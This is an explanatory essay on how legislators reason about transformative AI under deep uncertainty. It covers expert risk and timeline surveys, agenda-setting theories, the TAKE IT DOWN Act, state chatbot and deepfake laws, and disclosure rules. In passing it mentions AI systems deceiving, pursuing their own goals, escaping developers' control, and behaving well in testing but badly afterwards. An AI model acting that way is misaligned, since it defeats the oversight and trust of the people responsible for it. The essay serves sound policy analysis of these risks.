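# How legislators reason about transformative AI when its outcomes are deeply uncertain

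## What legislators do not know about AI, and how issues reach them

Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom are deciding what the law should require of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. The hardest part concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for good or ill. Legislators have no earlier case to copy, so they rely on experts, who disagree with one another. A member of Congress preparing for a vote in late 2026 can find well-informed people who think AI may beat top specialists at nearly every task before 2028, and others who expect a similar milestone around 2050. Some experts put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe this decade below one percent, while at least one prominent researcher puts the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Legislators still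 have to decide, and letting a bill die in committee is also a decision, because it leaves existing law in force.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated risk in the strict sense, where people can work out the odds, from cases where they cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from experience about how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A legislature setting a speed limit is in much the same position. Its members have accident counts for different speeds, so the facts are more or less settled and they can argue about how much travel time a life is worth.

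Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the policy research organisation RAND built a planning method around the idea in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Many decision theorists think the line between risk and uncertainty is artificial, because anyone willing to bet on an event has in effect given it a probability, with or without records to support it. That argument is reasonable for one person choosing alone, but it helps less in a chamber of 435 members, who may each have their own probability and cannot oblige the others to accept it. Whether such ignorance is a reason to wait or to act is a separate dispute.

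### How far apart the experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries answered anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then revised their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert chose the risks they knew best from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to 2030. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design.

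The panel's estimates depend heavily on the definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to institutions on a civilisational scale. Hurricane Katrina, which did roughly $125 billion of damage, would meet the financial threshold. One expert thinking of cybercrime and another thinking of an engineered pandemic could therefore give the same probability for very different harms. The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Most expected harm around the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic harm, especially for risks with no historical frequency on which to base an estimate. Disagreement of this kind is close to a textbook description of deep uncertainty.

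Saeri and colleagues also asked what would change if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The 21.5% figure fell to 12%, but five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 dropped below 5%. This is the most useful part of the study for legislators because it bears on whether a law would help. It is also the weakest part, because the team deliberately left the efforts undefined, so each expert imagined a different set of policies.

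Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The institute's expert panel put the chance of AI causing one at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Four leading AI models, which the institute now also uses as forecasters, gave median estimates of 0.47% and 6%. The institute contrasts these figures with a 25% estimate of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman reports higher estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He writes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date attached, and that Marcus Williams of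 OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate nor coordinate a slowdown. Both are secondhand reports of the opinions of individuals who chose to speak.

A legislator who doubts all of this can cite another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports answers from 4,260 AI researchers approached in June and July 2024. In response to an open question, the researchers named what worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to public debate about extinction.

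People often read too much into the 3% figure. The question asked researchers for a single worry, so someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could still have answered misinformation. A further 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act as people intend and stay under their authority. For this reason, Karanam, who coded most of the answers, cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The answers also date from mid-2024, and AI has advanced a long way since then.

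Survey results also depend on who answers. Saeri and colleagues included some experts who volunteered, and they warn that such people may worry more than their peers. They add that specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%. They also found that researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable were about five times as likely as other researchers to name extinction or alignment as their main worry, though few in either group did (5% and 1%).

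Expert disagreement seems to have deeper causes than sampling. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can always switch off and the other of advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the literature on AI safety, and Field concludes that the AI safety community should start by explaining its concepts better. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. The sample is also small.

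Forecasts of timing show the same spread. The table compares three sources. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is a large survey of researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from an expert panel. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, gives the latest forecast from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario "AI 2027".

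| Who answered, and when | What would have to happen | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines outperform humans at every task | Even odds by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | Even odds by 2116 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | A commercial system beats nine in ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median year 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
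| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Definitions explain part of the gap. The first two rows come from the same people in the same month, yet their answers are 69 years apart. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that wording alone can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. But they also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts can depend heavily on a single assumption, such as whether the length of task that AI can complete will grow at an accelerating rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that strong disagreement on this point can produce "vastly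 different predictions".

Forecasters also change their minds faster than legislatures can follow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, still gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone who signed the update thought it would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, mainly because the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The forecast behind a bill drafted in August would have been out of date before most committees could have held a hearing.

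Forecasters' past accuracy gives legislators some guidance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of events and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be too slow, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders, whose claims legislators have good reason to discount, came closest, erring slightly on the optimistic side. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. People who underestimated what AI could do have not necessarily underestimated how much harm it will cause, and there is almost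 nothing to score on harm.

### What limits a legislature

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who answer constituents' letters and follow every other subject before Congress as well as AI. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has since built up a technology team, but members still get much of their technical advice from witnesses and lobbyists with a stake in the answer. State legislatures, which have passed many of the American AI laws, often have fewer resources. The Texas legislature, for example, meets in regular session for 140 days every two years.

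Congressional committees divide work by subject, and AI falls under many of them. Questions of legal liability go to the judiciary committees, and consumer protection goes to the commerce committees. Export controls on AI chips belong to the banking committee in the Senate and the foreign affairs committee in the House. When Kokotajlo testified to senators on September 30, 2026, the AI Futures Project listed his audience as the subcommittee that covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. A broad bill may need several chairs to agree, and any of them can delay it by not acting on it.

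Short terms make it easy for legislators to leave distant dangers to their successors. A representative who won a seat in November 2026 would have to win eleven more elections to be in office in 2050, the expert panel's median year. If the AI Futures Project is right, the same representative will face the question in the first term. In either case, voters give representatives little reason to prepare. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), found that American voters reward a governing party for disaster relief but barely at all for disaster preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. A representative who prevents a disaster has no victims or rescues to show voters.

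Laws are also hard to fix once passed. A federal bill needs the approval of both chambers and the president, and usually sixty votes in the Senate. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and many people soon judged it too weak, but Congress did not overhaul it until 2016. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues count four leading AI companies that released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. Legislators can draw opposite lessons from this difference in speed. Some conclude that they should not put rules into law that they cannot easily correct, and others that they should pass strong rules while they have the votes.

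Individual legislators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have less say over when a subject comes up than members of the US Congress do. In the EU, only the Commission can formally propose most laws, and in the UK, the government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable. A member of Congress can introduce a bill on almost any day the chamber sits. Nearly all such bills die, and attention has a lot to do with which ones move forward.

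### Three theories of attention

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. It describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, officials come to see a condition as a problem because an indicator changes or a crisis occurs. In the second, specialists draft and rework proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, which changes with elections, public mood and new committee chairs. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then attach their existing proposals to the current problem. If nobody has a workable draft, the window closes and another may not open for years, so bills that pass after a crisis were often drafted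 before it.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) seeks to explain why policy barely changes for decades and then changes a great deal at once. Congress cannot attend to everything, so it leaves most subjects to a small circle of committees, agencies and interest groups that share a favourable view of the policy and respond to complaints with minor adjustments. This arrangement breaks down when critics change how the issue is seen and take it to a new venue, such as a court or a rival committee. Each new participant draws in others, and attention grows. A new arrangement then forms, which can last as long as the old one. The book's best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. Through the 1950s and early 1960s, a circle of supportive officials and firms ran it and presented it as a source of cheap energy. Opponents persuaded people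 to see it as dangerous, new committees and state regulators became involved, and the old arrangement collapsed within about a decade.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how such bursts can start with a focusing event, a sudden, public event that draws attention to a problem and gives advocates of action an opening. Officials and the public learn of it at the same time, so insiders lose their usual chance to manage the story first. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more policy work than hurricanes did. He traced the difference to more than damage alone, pointing to the seismologists and engineers who were already organised around earthquakes and had proposals to offer.

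### Why legible harms come first

Together, the three accounts predict that legible harms will reach legislators first. A legible harm has identifiable victims, a known cause and a legal category that already fits it. A fabricated sexual image of a real schoolgirl is one example. She can testify, investigators can trace the image to an app, and the law already punishes people who share intimate pictures without consent. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal are both already defined, and hardly anyone campaigns against the bill. The bill can go through a committee that already handles the subject, so it needs none of the upheaval that Baumgartner and Jones describe. Similar cases keep occurring, so its sponsors don't have to wait for a single major disaster.

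Diffuse harms, such as a slow loss of entry-level jobs across many occupations, have victims but no single moment when the harm occurs and no single party to blame. Unprecedented harms, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control and causes mass deaths, have no victims yet and no settled legal category. On this account, neither kind gets legislators' attention until an event supplies what it lacks. The delay doesn't show how important a harm is, since legislators may get to a harm last because it is unlikely or because it has not happened yet.

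Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones, and Birkland all studied problems that left the legislature able to respond. This limits their theories more for AI than for oil spills, because the event that teaches Congress about AI catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050, so an opening for legislation will probably come. But it may come too late, or the harm may be too great, for a law to follow. A prominent warning might have the same effect as a disaster, and members of Congress had a chance to find out after September 2026. None of the three theories predicts when an opening will come, and they explain past laws better than they predict new ones.

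Legislators have responded to this uncertainty in four main ways. Some regulate harms that have already occurred and wait to address others until they appear. Some require companies to disclose what they know about their most capable models, so that legislators can base later votes on better evidence. Some want to ban or license the most advanced systems before there is proof of harm. Others hold off on legislating because they think a law written in ignorance may do more damage than the technology.

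## Regulating harms that have already happened

Many legislators would rather write AI law for harms that people have already suffered than for harms that experts predict. This approach lets them vote without first settling the arguments about timelines and catastrophe.

### Why supporters want evidence first

Politicians openly demanded evidence in 2024, when the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in the US House, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of that kind from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*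 (2025) quotes both politicians and disagrees with them.

Conservatives make a similar case based on how law works. In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) found that states mostly set rules for their own use of AI and then regulate "where harms are easy to see and enforce". They approve because courts already know what fraud and misleading advertising are, so a state can apply existing consumer law to a scam that uses AI without first defining AI. But a comprehensive AI code may go out of date quickly, and legislators may regret it.

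Regulating harms that have already happened also has practical advantages. Staff can check a victim's testimony against records. Legislators can later judge whether the law worked by seeing whether complaints fell. Members of both parties can vote for the bill without accepting a particular prediction about where AI is heading.

### The "normal technology" argument

The most developed theory behind this position comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI may transform society, but over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They disagree with people who treat AI as a potential superintelligence and want government to act on that basis now.

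Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended, resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurement settled the matter. Similarly, they argue, the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and research can help establish whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would do little to narrow the estimate.

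They also expect people to notice dangerous behaviour while the stakes are low. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. This is probably the most contested step in the argument, because it assumes that small failures come before large ones, and an AI system could behave well in testing and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect deception.

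Their third argument is about legitimacy. AI catastrophe has no past record from which to estimate its odds, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as personal judgments. They conclude that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, as distinct from the companies with money at stake, did so for this reason.

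They want resilience instead, meaning the capacity to absorb a harm and recover from it. Some resilience measures should help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and mandatory reports of serious incidents. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that when malicious programs began spreading across the internet, defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and did not restrict access to computers. Screening synthetic DNA orders would likewise make a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker had used AI.

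Kapoor and Narayanan also say that a law needs an especially strong justification when it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Punishing someone who publishes a fake nude image of a classmate does none of these things. Requiring the website to remove the image comes a little closer, since the website did not make it.

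A review in the legal journal Jotwell says the argument gives no reason to oppose laws on present harms such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Other critics reject the argument's premise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that technologies can have gradual effects at first without being normal, so slow early adoption is little evidence of what comes later. That objection seems right, but the point about legitimacy still holds, because a legislature has to justify its restrictions to people who don't share its forecast.

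### From a complaint to a federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest American example of a law that started with victims. On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend's messages that a classmate had copied photographs of her and her friends from social media, used an AI app to turn them into nude images, and spread them on Snapchat. Later that month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that classmates in Westfield, New Jersey, had done much the same to her.

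The existing rules almost covered the case. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Take It Down* (2025) records the testimony of Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, at a hearing in Dallas in June 2024. She said that when she asked for help, the school board told her nothing in the student code of conduct applied to AI images. Prosecutors charged the boy with distributing harmful material to a minor, a misdemeanour, and he got probation. Snapchat did not respond to the sheriff's warrant or to the family's requests. The images stayed up for eight and a half months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company.

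*Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025) reports that McAdams went to Cruz's office, which drafted legislation. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024, leading a group of seven Republicans and seven Democrats. It made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, whether the images were real or AI-generated, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Francesca Mani told the Dallas hearing that the issue was "pretty black and white".

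The drafters had to work around Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from civil liability for what their users post, because technology companies fight almost any bill that affects it. They gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), under its existing power to police unfair and deceptive business practices, and Meta and Snapchat publicly supported the bill.

Even so, the bill nearly failed. In December 2024 its supporters added it to a spending deal, which collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged members to reject it. Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee the following month and made the bill a priority. According to LegisLetter's *S. 146*, a record of the bill's progress, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on February 13, 2025, and the House by 409 votes to 2 on April 28. Between the two votes, Melania Trump held an event with Berry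 and Mani, and a spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that her support got the bill to the House floor quickly. President Trump signed it on May 19.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports the first conviction under the act, of an Ohio man who pleaded guilty on April 9, 2026. More than nineteen months passed between the complaint and the signing of the act, and platforms had another year to prepare for the 48-hour rule, which took effect in May 2026. Berry and Mani had raised the problem, and Cruz's office had a proposal by June 2024, but the bill then waited eight months for favorable politics, in Kingdon's sense. Although hardly any member opposed it, it needed a new committee chair and the First Lady's support to pass.

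Critics of the law did not dispute the harm. Twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned senators that people could misuse the removal process to suppress lawful speech. Some Democrats doubted that a weakened FTC could keep up with the requests. Evidence of harm had settled whether Congress should act, but it was much less useful for deciding how to write the remedy.

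Laws on companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or romantic partner, have spread in a similar way since parents began blaming chatbots for their children's suicides. California and New York passed the first of these laws in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on the subject in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14. Republicans had full control of eight of the 14 states, and Democrats had full control of the other six. Most of the laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and set rules on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. The parties still disagree over how far to require age checks and parental supervision, which Republican-backed bills are more likely to include.

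### What state legislatures introduce and pass

Success on two subjects does not show what legislatures do in general. *The State of State AI*, by Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The largest group, at 14.6%, dealt with government's own use of AI. Next came automated systems for high-risk decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, at 11.7%, followed by generative AI at 10.9%, employment at 9.6% and health at 8.8%. Bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models, made up 2.9%, or six or seven bills.

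That 2.9% is weaker evidence than it appears to be that legislators neglect the most advanced AI. Chatbots, whose harms are about as legible as any, accounted for only 3.8%, and a separate "AI safety" category accounted for 5.4%. Gluck and colleagues also left out election bills and changes to criminal law, which include many deepfake bills. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, based on a tracker of state AI legislation, found 125 deepfake bills in 2025 alone and more than 400 since 2019. Adding them to the Future of Privacy Forum's list would shrink the frontier share further and greatly enlarge the share for legible harms.

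States enacted about 9% of the 210 AI bills counted by the Future of Privacy Forum. Broad frameworks did especially badly. Of the bills on high-risk automated decisions, only five got beyond one chamber, and 19 never moved past introduction. The Connecticut senate cut one such bill down to little more than transparency rules, and it still did not become law. CAID attributes the success of deepfake bills to their narrow definition of harm and their use of existing law. But by CAID's own count, states enacted only about 8% of the deepfake bills that set rules or penalties. That is no better than the Forum's figure for AI bills in general, though the comparison is rough because the two counts use different methods. CAID says that bills on intimate images did better than other deepfake bills, but gives no rate. Harms that are easy to identify plainly attract more bills, but there is less evidence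 that any one of those bills is more likely to pass.

State legislation in 2026 mostly fit the same pattern. Brennen found that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data centre laws by July 1, compared with 121 and 27 a year earlier. The AI laws included the chatbot laws and at least six restricting how health insurers use AI. Only a handful of states considered frontier safety laws like those California and New York passed in 2025, and by July only Illinois was close to enacting one. But Colorado sharply cut back its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections of that type.

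States also had another reason to choose as they did. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome, but he listed child safety and data centres among the subjects to leave to the states. Some legislators may have chosen to regulate chatbots because they expected the law to survive. Brennen thinks the order probably influenced the mix, but that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

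### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what federal officials and legislators write about. It covers 684 documents from an archive of AI-specific laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, each with its last major activity between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. It uses the same 24 risks as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues.

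Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored every document on each risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 if it set out comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The researchers call a score of 3 good coverage. They then calculated how many documents mentioned each risk and what share of those covered it in detail. The table shows a selection of the results.

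| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26.1% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 42.9% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
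| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19.4% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 | 0% |

In the table, dangerous capabilities are near the top and jobs and the environment near the bottom, so officials are not simply putting present harms ahead of future ones. Forty documents cover dangerous capabilities in detail, although much of the harm people fear from them has not happened. Illustrators and writers have complained for years that AI undercuts their work, yet no document in the collection contains detailed measures against the devaluation of human effort.

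Whether a harm gets regulated therefore seems to depend less on whether it is near-term or long-term than on whether it fits an existing legal category. Governments already have criminal offences, export rules and agencies for weapons and hacking, so an official who worries about AI in those fields knows which office to contact. But a publisher that replaces an illustrator with an image generator has usually broken no law, and no single company is responsible for devaluing illustration. Hung and colleagues similarly find that gaps tend to occur where harm is indirect, cumulative or complex, or where nobody is clearly responsible.

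The pattern has exceptions. Hung and colleagues suggest that risks with an established regulatory category are also likely to get operational detail, but in their figures privacy and system security both fall below the median risk for detail. Having a legal category seems to predict whether officials mention a risk better than whether they do much about it. Few documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, which has no settled legal category, but those that do are as likely to treat it in detail as documents on privacy are to treat privacy. Environmental law, though, is a long-established category with many rules, and only two documents use it.

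A competing explanation is that dangerous capabilities may get attention mainly because defence does. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, and Congress passes a defence bill every year. MIT researchers, whose larger mapping of about 1,000 documents supplied the scores, list several other possible causes, including how mature a topic is in policy debate and how directly it matches established regulatory concepts. Document counts alone can't distinguish between these causes.

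### What state committees wrote about

Reports from study committees show more of legislators' reasoning than bills do. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 had published reports. It scored how each report covered the benefits and the risks of AI on each subject, giving 0 if the report ignored them, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. On government services, the 18 reports together earned 83% of the available points for benefits and 58% for risks. On health, the figures were 63% and 47%. On agriculture, the reports discussed several benefits and no risks.

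The committees had reasons to look for benefits. Eleven of the 18 reports cited economic growth as a motive, and ten cited improving government operations. The committees also heard a great deal from companies. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

Migineishvili and colleagues then compared the risks in the reports with those in a large collection of research papers. None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, which 48% of the papers discuss. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in about one in six reports, compared with 57% of the papers. Half the reports mentioned AI working worse for some groups than for others, compared with 17% of the papers. Inequality and worse jobs came up in 44% of the reports, about the same share as in the research. State officials do notice the threat to jobs, so it probably gets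 little attention in federal documents for some reason other than simple oversight.

The comparison somewhat favors the researchers, because the collected papers set out to catalogue risks, while a committee might have only a page or two for them. Most of the reports date from 2023 to 2025, and one is from 2020. They fairly record how state officials approached AI when they were first learning about it, but are a poor guide to what those officials think at the end of 2026.

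### The limits of counting documents

Counts of state AI laws for 2025 differ. Brennen counts 159, while Jamison and Palacios Figueroa count roughly 100. Gluck and colleagues, who looked only at bills with direct effects on private companies, had found eleven by October, with nine more awaiting a governor's decision. Each total is defensible under its own definition. Keyword searches also introduce errors. CAID's tracker lists no deepfake bill in Michigan, yet Jamison and Palacios Figueroa cite Michigan's law against sexual deepfakes as an example of bipartisan success.

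A count of bills also gives one that dies in committee the same weight as a major statute. In 2025, New York legislators considered 76 bills in the five most common subject areas and passed few of them, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter. Counting bills alone would rank New York as the more active regulator. The federal collection also mixes proposals with enacted law. A single law on frontier AI in California, where several leading AI companies are based, may affect the development of advanced AI more than a hundred bills on other subjects would.

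The scores in the federal study deserve caution as well. The project compared language models with human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model to score the rest. MIT warns that the model tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only use governance vocabulary. The amount of detail in a document is also a poor measure of its effect, because a long procedure may never work and a single sentence can impose a heavy penalty.

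The most serious problem, which bears directly on the idea of legal fit, is that the archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Experts in the Delphi study rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet fewer than 30% of the documents on any group of risks mention finance. Banks already answer to several regulators, so Congress may have seen little need for AI-specific rules. A harm that fits an existing legal category is easier to legislate on, but there is also less reason to do so. A low count of documents can therefore mean either that existing law doesn't cover a risk or that it already covers it well, and finding out which requires reading the law.

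### The harms that drop out

The main objection to waiting for evidence is that it favours action on harms that are easy to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that tobacco companies once used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Elliston Berry knew within hours that someone had wronged her, but an applicant whom a hiring program rejects may never learn that one was involved. Discrimination in hiring has been illegal across the United States since 1964, yet legislators abandoned broad laws on algorithmic discrimination, a current harm that already had a legal category. Having visible victims seems to matter at least as much to legislators as fitting existing law.

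The approach works even less well for diffuse and unprecedented harms. A legislature that always waits for a demonstrated harm will tend to act late on both, however carefully it weighs the evidence.

One reply is that slow harms can become visible to legislators when someone finds a way to measure them. Federal documents contain almost no detail about AI's environmental effects, but state legislators responded quickly when those effects reached household electricity bills. Oklahoma now requires utilities to charge data centres for the costs they impose on the grid, and Idaho limits where they can draw cooling water. These laws address only the part of the problem that meters can measure. Legislators can also expand narrow laws. A California bill would extend the state's companion chatbot law by requiring companies to assess risks before release, which goes beyond responding to injuries.

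Resilience is the stronger reply because it does not depend on knowing which harm will come. But it doesn't fully support what legislatures are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses, concentrated power and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. Several of these are the slow harms that barely appear in the federal documents. Their theory gives as much reason to want legislatures to go beyond deepfakes as to be sceptical of laws against superintelligence.

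Governments have not built much resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record "underwhelming" and blame a federal system in which many agencies must cooperate and any of several bodies can block progress. Voters barely reward disaster preparedness, so legislators have little reason to fix this. Without spending on preparedness, governments cannot rely on resilience to deal with an unprecedented harm.

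Some resilience measures could also make matters worse if the forecasts of superintelligence are right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful models, including models anyone can download, because it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A legislature can do that only if it learns in time what the newest systems can do, and the companies that build them hold most of that information.

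## Requiring disclosure before deciding on stronger rules

A California law requires AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report the worst incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modelled on it, and the European Union has stricter rules of the same type. Supporters reason that nobody outside the companies yet knows enough to write good safety standards, so a first law should produce evidence.

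### The evidence dilemma and trigger rules

In January 2025, about a hundred experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report with the backing of some thirty countries. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" that legislators face when AI changes faster than researchers can study its risks. If they act early on thin evidence, their rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a serious harm may happen before the rules are in place.

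*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law led by Scott Singer, presents disclosure as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies know the technology best, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, but it requires them to publish the evidence behind those practices and keeps the power to check it. Singer and several of his co-writers also worked on the state report that first proposed this approach, so they are sympathetic to it.

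The case for requiring disclosure first is stronger for AI than for most industries because much of the evidence is private. An academic can test a publicly available chatbot, but not a model that a company uses only internally. But this approach assumes that little will go wrong while legislators are learning, and whether that is a reasonable risk is partly a question for decision theory.

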